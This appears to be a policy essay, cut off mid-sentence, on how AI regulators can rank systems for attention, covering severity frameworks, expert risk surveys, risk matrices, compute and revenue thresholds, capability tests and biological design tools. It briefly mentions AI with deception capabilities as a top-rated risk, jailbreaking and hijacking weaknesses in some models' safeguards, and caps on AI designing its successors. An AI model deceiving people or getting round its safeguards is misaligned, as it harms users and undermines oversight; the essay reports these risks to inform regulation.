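Suppose an established system has 1 million users a month and harms one in 1,000 of them, or 1,000 people a month. A newer system has 200,000 users a month, harms them at the same rate and doubles its users every six months. It harms 200 people a month now but will harm 1,600 a month by the time an 18-month rule takes effect, so the regulator should address it first. If the newer system harmed only one user in 10,000, it would be harming 160 people a month by then, and the regulator should start with the established system.

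Regulators can't do much to make growth more predictable, but they can shorten the delay. If parliament has already passed a law for a type of system and the regulator only has to apply it to a particular service, the process might take 6 months instead of 18. For a service that doubles every six months, the trigger then rises from 5 million users to 20 million. By that point, many of the services that were never going to reach 40 million will have stopped growing.

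## How can the severity of possible harm be compared?

Wider use of an AI system multiplies any harm it does, so a regulator also has to judge how severe that harm is. Severity depends on how grave the harm is for each person, how many people it affects, and whether anyone can undo it.

The number of people harmed, the gravity of the harm and whether it can be repaired often lead to different rankings. Suppose a billing assistant overcharges 10,000 customers by €50 each, and a hospital's scheduling tool delays one patient's cancer diagnosis by a year. The first error affects far more people, but refunds would repair it. The second does much graver harm, which may be permanent. Most people would deal with the hospital first, but there is no formula for how many overcharged customers it would take to change that.

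### The United Nations rule

The three-part definition comes from human rights policy. In its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the United Nations says companies should judge the severity of their effects on people by "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale means how grave the harm is, and scope means how many people it affects. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles unanimously in June 2011, according to Privacy International's *United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*.

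Under Principle 24, companies that cannot address every harm at once should start with those that are most severe or that a delay would make impossible to remedy. The second condition can put a less severe harm first. Suppose an insurer's software has wrongly refused €5,000 claims from 400 people, and the insurer can still pay them next year. In a month, another of its programs will delete records that 50 people need to prove smaller claims. The refused claims are the more severe harm, but the insurer should save the records first.

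The principles also say that a small company can have severe effects and must then take corresponding measures. This is a good reason not to rely on user thresholds alone.

A regulator has to compare harms across companies, so it can't simply copy Principle 24. The UN defines severity relative to a company's other harms, which means every company has a "most severe" harm, even if it is trivial. Principle 24 also leaves out probability, which matters much more for a harm that may never happen than for one that already has.

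### The EU and Council of Europe factors

Under Article 7 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can add new uses to the Act's list of high-risk systems. A new use must fall within an area already on the list, such as employment or law enforcement, and be at least as risky as the uses already there. To judge the risk, the Commission must consider eleven criteria. These include how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, how widely the system is used, any harm it has already done, and whether a human can override it. The Commission must also consider whether people can opt out, whether they are in a weak position, what benefits the system brings, and what protection existing law offers.

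The Act does not weight these criteria. Its approach to reversibility is also unusual, because the Commission must not treat any harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. This stops a company from arguing that its errors don't matter because people can appeal. But Article 7 covers only these kinds of harm, so the criterion does little to distinguish a death from the loss of a benefit payment that a tribunal restores within a week.

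The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has published a voluntary method for governments and companies, the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). A project team lists a system's possible harms and assesses the gravity, scope, reversibility and probability of each. Scope includes how long the harm lasts and what share of a vulnerable group it affects. For example, a system that allocates public benefits may affect a large share of people on low incomes.

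HUDERIA treats the reversibility of a harm as dependent on the victim. If a payment is wrongly withheld for six months, the error is reversible for a family that can live on savings until the money arrives, but a family without savings may lose its home in the meantime.

Teams can choose how to combine the four variables. HUDERIA suggests that any method should consider both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many, but it doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. Two teams could therefore follow it correctly and rank the same systems differently.

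### Choice and distribution

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes four dimensions for deciding which systems to regulate: severity, voluntariness, scale and distribution. Scale is how widely companies or agencies have deployed a system, not how serious the harm is. Voluntariness is whether people can avoid the system or contest its decisions, and distribution is which groups bear the harm.

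Software that helps allocate organs for transplant may need very little computing power and affect few patients, but those patients could die, and they can't go elsewhere. A rule based on computing power or number of users would miss this software.

A count of errors also doesn't show how unequally they are distributed. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to three lenders, and every lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. That makes 300 wrongful refusals. If the lenders use different models whose errors are unrelated, only about one person is refused by all three. If they use the same model and it makes the same errors each time, all three refuse the same 100 people. An auditor who examined each lender separately would find the same error rate in both cases.

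The frameworks overlap, but none covers everything:

| Factor | UN principles | EU AI Act, Article 7 | HUDERIA | Raman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number affected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through how widely the system is deployed |
| Reversibility | Yes | Yes, but harm to health, safety or rights never counts as easily reversible | Yes, and it depends on the victim | Not separately |
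| Probability | Not in the rule on what to address first | Partly, through past harm and documented concerns | Yes | Not separately |
| Whether people can avoid the system | Not separately | Yes | Not separately | Yes |
| Which groups bear the harm | Companies should pay special attention to vulnerable groups | Yes | Yes, as part of gravity and scope | Yes |
| Benefits of the system | No | Yes | Yes, when deciding whether to use it at all | No |

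Article 7 of the EU AI Act covers fundamental rights, disproportionate harm to particular groups and the ability to opt out, as well as health and safety. Raman and colleagues' criticism that the Act emphasises health and safety over bias is therefore too harsh on this article. But Article 7 only governs changes to the high-risk list, so it does not help a regulator decide which of the systems already on the list to examine first.

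Voluntariness and distribution are partly moral considerations. Many people think that the state owes more protection to a benefit claimant than to someone who chose a risky product, even when the harm itself is no worse. Choice also matters in practice, because customers can limit the damage by leaving a bad service, while claimants have to stay. Companion chatbots are harder to classify, because a teenager who freely chose one may later find it very hard to stop using it.

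### What 272 experts think

One way to compare very different harms is to ask many experts to rate them on the same scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) did this with 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the other answers and the reasons for them, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

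The experts considered 24 types of risk, each rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity to show how likely each level was over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
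| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

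These five risks had the highest average severity if companies and governments took no further measures against AI risks:

| Risk | Mean severity | Mean probability of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competition that pushes developers or states to release unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
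| People using AI for cyberattacks or weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. These chances can't be added up. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were unrelated, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. If they all depended on the same events, the chance could be as low as 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint estimate and think the risks are probably related.

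The order within the top five means little, because the averages are almost identical. The mean severity is also less informative than the probability of catastrophe, because risks with the same mean can differ greatly in expected harm. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm scores 3, and so does one that is equally likely to be negligible or catastrophic. Measured in physical harm, the first would cause at most 99 casualties, while the second would cause more than 500,000 deaths on average.

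Saeri and colleagues warn that the same level may not represent equal severity across different kinds of harm. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as 100 million deaths instead of 1 million. The lower levels look uneven too, since election interference shares a level with a loss of $10,000. The financial scale has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. The researchers raised the threshold for a catastrophe after a pilot test because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

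The probabilities are the experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, not how far the whole group could be wrong. People who agree to take a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The researchers report that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but a 20% estimate would meet that standard even if the platforms' forecast were 2%.

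The experts' top concerns also did not always match their severity ratings. When all the experts could choose three top concerns from the full list, excessive reliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth, but it ranked twentieth by severity. The experts may have been influenced by how noticeable this problem is, or they may have cared about something the scale did not measure.

### From risks to systems

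The study ranks types of risk, so a regulator can't use it directly to choose between a companion chatbot and a biological design tool. Some of these risks, such as competition between developers, don't come from any one system, and others, such as false information, can come from almost any chatbot.

To get from risks to systems, a regulator has to list the systems that could contribute to each risk and then estimate how much each one adds. If the chance of a catastrophe is 20% with a particular system on the market and 19.9% without it, the system adds 0.1 percentage points. Its contribution may be close to zero if attackers could easily switch to an equally capable alternative. The regulator also has to consider who is exposed and what safeguards exist. The same system can contribute to several risks, so the regulator has to combine its contributions without counting the same harm twice.

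Records of past incidents are an alternative to expert opinion, but people also disagree about how severe those incidents were. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which editors of the AI Incident Database often gave the same incident different severity ratings, partly because they had incomplete information. The paper's method uses only the order of severity levels, so it does not need to assume how much worse one level is than the next. It measures how unevenly each type of harm is distributed, and political and physical harm were the most concentrated. The ranking stayed stable when the researchers altered the ratings, but it depends on which incidents somebody recorded, so it can't correct for harms that never reach the news.

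### Why risk matrices can mislead

Many organisations combine severity and probability in a risk matrix, a table with one on each axis and a priority level in each cell. HUDERIA lists such matrices among the methods a team could use. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) says they are popular because they are simple, use traffic-light colours and need little or no data.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed risk matrices mathematically and found that they can put risks in the wrong order. This can happen in a simple invented matrix that counts probability as high from 50% and damage as high from €5 million. A system gets high priority if both are high, medium priority if one is, and low priority if neither is.

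| System | Probability of failure this year | Damage | Priority in the matrix | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam marking | 10% | €6.5 million | Medium | €650,000 |
| Customer-service chatbot | 60% | €1.5 million | Medium | €900,000 |
| Tenant screening | 30% | €4.5 million | Low | €1,350,000 |
| Benefit-fraud scoring | 40% | €3.5 million | Low | €1,400,000 |

Each low-priority system has more expected harm than either medium-priority one, so the matrix ranks all four medium-low pairs in the wrong order. A coin toss would get about half of them right. This happens because the low-priority systems, tenant screening and fraud scoring, fall just below both limits, while the medium-priority systems are above one limit but far below the other.

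A risk matrix is most likely to rank risks wrongly when more damaging failures are also rarer. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), Cox showed that a matrix can then be worse than choosing at random. AI systems often follow this pattern, since chatbots make small mistakes every day and disasters are rare.

Better design helps people read a matrix. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a study in which people correctly answered 11 of 18 questions comparing risks when they used a version whose cells get larger as the risk increases. The British government used the same shape in its 2020 National Risk Register. But better design can't restore the differences lost by sorting numbers into bands. A regulator that knows enough to place a system in a band usually knows enough to give a rough range, such as a 20% to 40% chance of €3 million to €6 million in damage. That range gives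 an expected harm of between €600,000 and €2.4 million, and shows how uncertain the ranking is.

### What software security adds

Security teams have a similar problem because they usually know of more software flaws than they can fix. Two common scores help them rank these flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use it in the next 30 days.

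Suppose a team has 400 flaws with high severity scores and can fix 100 of them this month. Attackers will use 12 of the 400. If the team considers only severity and picks 100 at random, it will fix about 3 of those 12. If it also ranks the 400 by predicted attacks, and the top 100 include 9 of the 12, it fixes three times as many of the flaws attackers will use with the same amount of work. The numbers are invented, but the problem is general because a severity score doesn't show which of several equally severe flaws attackers will use.

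Ranking flaws only by the probability of attack would also be a mistake, because a flaw that lets attackers deface a web page would count as much as one just as likely to be attacked that lets them shut down a hospital.

Regulators can copy this approach where AI systems leave records. For example, a welfare agency's past errors can help predict how many more it will make. Rare attacks are much harder to predict, and the attackers may react to the prediction. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that methods designed for engineered systems generally don't suit terrorism, because terrorists look for information and study their options before they act. If a regulator leaves a biological design tool unprotected because it considers misuse unlikely, that decision may attract attackers.

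### Rare catastrophes and everyday harm

The hardest comparison is between an unlikely catastrophe and a smaller harm that happens every day. People who would address catastrophes first can argue that even a very unlikely one has a large expected death toll. According to Saeri and colleagues, forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe with 800 million deaths by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Even the lowest estimate implies 80,000 expected deaths. Their own panel's estimates were far higher, but for a much less severe event.

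A catastrophe also leaves little opportunity to learn. A government can respond to a scandal over benefit payments by investigating, compensating the victims and changing the rules, but new rules can't help people who have already died in a pandemic caused by an engineered virus. The UN's principle of acting first where delay would make harm irremediable supports giving priority to such catastrophes.

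The best reply is that such small probabilities are largely guesswork, and a guess of 0.001% would put the expected toll at only 8,000. Anyone can also move a risk up the list by imagining a larger disaster. A regulator that always addressed the risk with the largest product of probability and damage might never get to people whom a system is harming now, even though the regulator knows who they are and how to help them.

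Working on present harms can also prepare regulators for worse ones. Raman and colleagues want regulators to prioritise current harms for this reason, and argue that existing policies tend to target acute risks over harms that spread slowly through society. Regulators who have learned to obtain records and check companies' claims will be better prepared for a crisis. But that experience has limits, because auditing a welfare program doesn't teach them how to test a model for knowledge of biological weapons.

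When people disagree about which of two systems should come first, a regulator can calculate the probability at which the order would change. Suppose one system causes 100 deaths a year and another might cause a single disaster that kills 1 million people. Their expected deaths per year are equal if the disaster has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year. The regulator then only has to judge whether the real chance is clearly above or below that figure. If experts' estimates fall on both sides of it, the calculation can't settle the order, and the regulator has to decide how much weight to give a disaster it can't rule out.

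Catastrophic and everyday harms also overlap more than the dispute suggests. The experts in the Delphi study put the chance of the concentration of power becoming catastrophic at 18%, although it would probably happen gradually. Everyday harm can be irreversible too. The Australian government could repay the money it took through Robodebt, but not undo the deaths connected with the scheme. A regulator that treated only sudden disasters as irreversible would have ranked Robodebt too low.

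## Can training compute or capability tests predict severity?

The severity of a harm is easiest to judge after it happens, but many legal duties only work if they start earlier. A developer has to protect a model from theft before anyone steals it, and look for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Legislators therefore have to decide which models need precautions without yet knowing what harm those models will do.

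*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls this an "evidence dilemma", which closely resembles the Collingridge dilemma. Most laws on advanced models deal with it by relying on a proxy for danger, usually the computing power used in training. The main alternative is to test what a model can do.

### Four kinds of threshold

After vetoing an AI safety bill in September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, sort possible thresholds for AI models into four families and compare each with a rule from another field:

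| Family | What a law could measure | Comparable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees or revenue | American businesses with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping injury records |
| Cost | Training compute or money spent on training | Plants that could emit more than a set tonnage of a pollutant each year need an air-quality permit |
| Model | Results of a test, such as finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
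| Impact | Number of users, or use in decisions about jobs, housing or benefits | The EU's Digital Services Act sets extra duties for very large platforms |

They advise legislators to choose criteria based on the purpose of the law. A headcount or revenue threshold makes sense for sparing start-ups, capability test results for preventing misuse, and a measure of impact for addressing large-scale disruption.

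Legislators should then ask how early the quantity can be known, how accurately it can be measured, and whether outsiders can check it. A developer who learns only after release that a law applies can't go back and follow its rules on training data. Without outside checks, companies may decide for themselves that they are exempt, a problem Bommasani and colleagues cite in an earlier New York AI rule.

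Training compute, revenue, capability tests and observed impact do very differently on these three questions:

| Quantity | When is it known? | Can people measure it well? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the developer's plans | Fairly well, though new training techniques complicate the count | Partly; whoever runs the data centre can |
| Revenue | At the end of each year | Yes, from ordinary accounts | Yes, if the company publishes accounts |
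| Capability tests | After training | Not yet; experts disagree about which tests to trust | Yes, if they can run the model |
| Observed impact | After release | Poorly, especially for models that anyone can download | Partly, with data from many companies |

Training compute does best overall on these three questions, which helps explain why legislators like it. But the questions only establish whether a threshold is practical. A measure could do even better on all three without predicting how dangerous a system is.

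### Compute and revenue thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission can assess models below this figure using the number of users and the other factors in Annex XIII of the Act, such as the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), the amount of training data, the cost and energy use of training, and test results. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a risky model that falls below the numerical thresholds.

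California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU figure. This total includes compute the developer uses for later modifications. All developers above this threshold must report on new models and critical safety incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

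A developer's revenue indicates whether it can afford to comply, but doesn't measure how dangerous its models are. Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue uses its investors' money to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and a large company trains an identical one. The models could do the same damage, but under SB 53 only the large company has to explain how it manages catastrophic risks. If the large company bought the start-up, the full duties would apply to both models, because the law adds up the revenue of affiliated companies.

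Bommasani and colleagues advised against general thresholds based on the developer, because an influential AI company can be small by ordinary measures, while a huge retailer may only be experimenting with AI. SB 53 combines revenue with compute, which excludes such a retailer but can still miss the small AI company.

The $500 million revenue threshold was partly a political compromise. To satisfy the bill's opponents, legislators raised it from $100 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust a key definition by regulation (California Assembly, 2025). They acknowledged in the law that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be needed.

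SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, in place of the attorney general's power. The criteria for these recommendations include how early developers can tell that the law covers them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are close to the three questions that Bommasani and colleagues ask. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* shows no filing date for it. The legislature would still have to act on any recommendation.

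New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks. A wealthy start-up with little revenue could therefore escape that duty there too.

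California may go further. In November 2026 the state published recommendations, not yet law, for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. Independent experts would test models during training, development and deployment. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, which would limit what a developer does with a model rather than the model's size. Universal standards would make the choice of compute threshold less important, but someone would still have to decide which companies' compliance to check first.

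### Where training compute misleads

Halstead writes in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that training compute strongly predicts what language models can do. However, this relationship changes over time, and capability is only one part of risk.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that this efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate:

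*compute needed after t months = compute needed today ÷ 2^(t/16)*

If the training compute needed to reach a given capability keeps halving every 16 months, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take only 10^25 FLOP in about 53 months, a tenth of California's threshold.

Developers are also using more compute to train their largest models, so more models pass a fixed threshold. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but that other major developers would probably pass that level soon. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more models that are no longer unusual while missing efficient ones that are just as capable.

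Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, causes a different problem. Suppose the large model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the small one another 5 × 10^24. The small model may have much of the large one's ability, but its own training compute is below both the EU and Californian thresholds. SB 53 counts the compute used to modify an existing model, but its definition does not mention a separate teacher model.

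Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. Many models do better if they can work on a problem for longer. A customer who pays for an hour of computation on a hard problem may get a much better answer than one who pays for ten seconds, even though the training compute is the same.

Compute figures are also hard to compare between fields, because models for text, images or biology take very different amounts of compute to train. A single threshold will be too low for some and too high for others.

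Training compute doesn't show how a developer distributes a model or how well it prevents misuse. DeepSeek's models were below California's compute threshold in October 2025, but the Carnegie Endowment notes that in US government tests, they were far more vulnerable than similar American models to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). This weakness was in their safeguards, so even a perfect capability test would not have revealed it.

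### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these objections. In *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) call compute "an excellent initial filter" and recommend combining it with capability tests, exemptions and different levels of duty. Bommasani and colleagues are less enthusiastic and think that if legislators use compute at all, it may work best as a low-effort way to find models that need a closer look.

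A compute threshold can be worth using as a rough filter even if it misses some dangerous models. Suppose 8 of the 200 models a regulator knows of are dangerous, and a reliable test costs €100,000 per model. If 20 models are above the threshold, including 6 of the dangerous ones, the regulator can find those 6 for €2 million. To find the other 2, it would have to test the remaining 180 models for another €18 million.

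This depends on dangerous models being concentrated above the threshold. If the 8 were spread evenly among the 200, testing the 20 largest would find fewer than one on average, no better than testing 20 chosen at random. So compute can be a good filter for chatbots but a poor one for specialist models. A regulator could check this by testing a few randomly chosen models below the threshold each year. If it kept finding dangerous ones, it would need a lower threshold or a different filter.

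### What capability tests add

A test of whether a model can break into computer systems indicates the danger much more directly than the amount of compute used to train it. SB 53 already uses capability tests to assess risk. Compute and revenue determine which companies must have a safety framework, and the framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so two developers could get the same test result and draw different conclusions.

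Participants in a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* favoured "if–then" rules. For example, if a model can take over a simulated company network without human help, its developer must restrict access to the model. Such a rule works without an estimate of the probability of a real attack, which is useful when the estimate would be little more than a guess. But the rule can't show whether the benefits of the precaution outweigh its drawbacks.

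To estimate expected harm from a test result, a regulator has to consider everything else an attacker needs. If an attack has three steps, and an attacker's chances of completing them are 50%, 20% and 1%, the chance of completing all three is 0.1%.

| What the model does | Chances at each step | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50%, 20%, 1% | 0.1% |
| Makes the first step certain | 100%, 20%, 1% | 0.2% |
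| Raises the third step to 10% | 50%, 20%, 10% | 1% |

A model with a perfect score on the first step only doubles the danger, while a model that succeeds at the third step just one time in ten increases it tenfold. A regulator who tested only the first step would focus on the less dangerous model.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* follows this approach for one scenario, an attempt by individuals or very small groups to cause an epidemic. It identifies three technical barriers that make such attacks very unlikely and proposes test results that would indicate that AI was weakening them. It also stresses that other kinds of attack need their own analysis, so a reassuring result for this scenario would not show that a model is safe in general.

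Experts also disagree about which tests to trust. Bommasani and colleagues hope that the American and British testing institutes, and developers' own safety frameworks, will lead to some agreement. They suggest third-party audits as well, since a developer that tests its own model has a commercial interest in the result.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better than earlier models at hacking computer systems. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The model's abilities therefore got attention before it had many users or a record of harm.

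Mythos Preview's hacking results gave Anthropic a specific reason for caution and suggested that organisations with important software to protect should get access first. A compute threshold could have done neither, since at most it would have grouped the model with other large ones.

The research organisation Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. The distinction matters for severity because an attacker who can exploit known flaws mainly threatens organisations that are slow to install updates, while one who can find new flaws threatens everyone who uses the software.

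A regulator that had used the trend to plan its precautions would have expected this ability in about November 2026, so the precautions would have come seven months late. Testing each new model as it appears would avoid that mistake.

Test results did not settle how widely Anthropic should offer such a model. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The danger to the public then depended partly on how well those safeguards worked, which has to be tested separately. The case shows that a capability test can give early warning, but Anthropic was free to make both decisions itself, and another developer might not respond to such a warning.

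### Ranking biological design tools

Biological design tools are a hard case for compute thresholds because small research groups can build powerful ones cheaply. Halstead wrote in 2024 that no existing biological tool exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and that it was unclear whether such tools could count as general-purpose models. SB 53 covers only models that can do a wide range of tasks, so it would miss a specialised design tool however much compute its developer used.

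A lower compute threshold did not help much. A US executive order, since rescinded, set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Halstead identified only three publicly known models that appeared to exceed it. He argues that biological tools vary so much that compute is probably a less reliable guide to their risk.

Capability tests are also harder to use on design tools than on chatbots. Someone testing a chatbot usually checks whether it will give a novice information that experts already have. Someone testing a design tool might have to produce dangerous knowledge that nobody had before, then confirm it in a laboratory. Halstead therefore suggests that governments start by reviewing published research for evidence of what existing tools can do. Such a review is cheaper and safer than testing, but it can't detect an ability that nobody has written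 about.

The research institute RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have produced a ranking of these tools. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, sets out their method in six steps:

1. Define eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and vaccine design.
2. Search for tools in each category, which produced 1,131.
3. Select a shortlist of 57 advanced tools.
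4. Describe the shortlisted tools as a group, including when and where they appeared.
5. Assess each tool's potential for misuse, how mature it is and how easily people can get it.
6. Combine these assessments into one score.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the totals for the two higher ratings, which leaves 29 tools in the lowest group:

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | Response |
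|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Follow-up, case by case |
| Lowest | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

The index reduced 1,131 tools to 13 priorities, few enough for even a small office to examine. But the 23% figure is a share of an advanced shortlist, so it does not imply that about 260 of the 1,131 tools deserve a red rating.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that 61.5% of the red tools were fully open source, which is 8 of the 13. It also cites a separate study in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. The index counts availability towards the score, so open tools were more likely to be rated red. The 61.5% therefore doesn't show that developers are especially willing to share their most dangerous work.

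*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that puts the total number of tools at 1,107, reports that 82.5% of the 57 shortlisted tools had at least one open-source component. It found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was, which suggests that developers were not holding back the riskier tools.

Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the 57 tools it assessed, so outsiders can't check the ratings. Secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of the most dangerous tools could help malicious people find them. But it leaves a developer who thinks a rating is unfair, or a scientist who thinks a tool is missing, with little information to support a challenge. Independent reviewers could check the scores confidentially.

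The ratings will also go out of date. Almost as many tools appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. RAND is therefore developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which will update its assessments continuously. Software will search for new tools, and a language model will read their technical descriptions and help choose which ones experts should review. The public will see summaries, while trusted governments will get more detail. Developers will be able to enter a tool's features into a calculator that estimates its risk, though RAND says this will not certify that a tool is safe.

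### How much do these tools add to the danger?

The index ranks tools against each other, so it can't show how likely any of them is to contribute to an attack. Experts disagree about that likelihood. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the available studies, found them immature and often speculative, and concluded that the chatbots and biological tools of the time did not pose an immediate risk.

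One of their reasons is that an attacker with a design still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skills, and may fail at any stage. Another is that the tools were less useful in practice than their reputation suggested. Even the protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold, a celebrated program, gave worse results in some drug-design work than shapes measured by experiment.

Peppin and colleagues describe two chatbot experiments, with 45 and 100 participants, that compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet. Neither experiment found a statistically significant difference in how well the two groups could plan an attack. Experiments of this size can miss a modest effect, and these two tested models that are now more than two years old.

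Later evidence is more worrying but still incomplete. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said that AI systems could soon help users develop biological weapons, but called the evidence "limited and contested". The 2026 edition cites controlled studies and new tests suggesting that AI systems can help substantially more than the internet alone, and adds that larger studies are needed to confirm this. These findings concern AI systems in general, so they don't show how much a specialised design tool adds.

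The difference between chatbots and design tools may soon matter less. Until now, using a design tool has required scientific knowledge and programming skills. In a July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported that AI agents can already choose between biological tools and carry out initial tasks with them. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects scientists to send their questions to agents, which will run the specialised tools and explain the results, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Anyone with a capable assistant could then use a design tool that only a few thousand specialists can now operate. A regulator who assessed the assistant and the tool separately could miss this increase in risk.

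The two sides disagree less about what to examine first. Peppin and colleagues want more attention to models built specifically for biology and less to general-purpose models as a class. They also want studies of the whole path from an idea to an attack. That is compatible with Halstead's proposal for regular reviews of published research, which would cost developers nothing and could begin before anyone knows how large the risk is.

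Leading chatbot developers have already added safeguards to their most capable models, despite incomplete evidence. Waiting for better evidence is riskier with open design tools, because users can usually remove safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

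## What do tractability and neglectedness add?

To find where one more person would prevent the most harm, a regulator needs to know how much harm each AI problem is expected to cause, how much of the problem extra effort would solve (its tractability), and how much effort it already gets (its neglectedness). Even a perfect ranking by expected harm could waste staff time, because the worst problem may be one the regulator can't reduce or one that hundreds of people are already working on.

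People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited time and money, often use tractability and neglectedness as criteria. *Effective Altruism*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, lists three signs that a cause deserves priority: its scale, neglectedness and tractability. The movement's members mostly use these criteria to choose a career or a charity, so they can ignore a problem entirely. A regulator can't drop its legal duties, so it can apply the criteria only to the staff time it is free to allocate.

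### Three ratios that multiply

The most exact version is in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a non-profit that gives career advice. It turns the three signs into ratios:

*importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved*

*tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort*

*neglectedness = percentage increase in effort ÷ extra unit of effort*

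When you multiply the ratios, the share of the problem solved cancels out between the first two, and the percentage increase in effort cancels out between the last two. This leaves:

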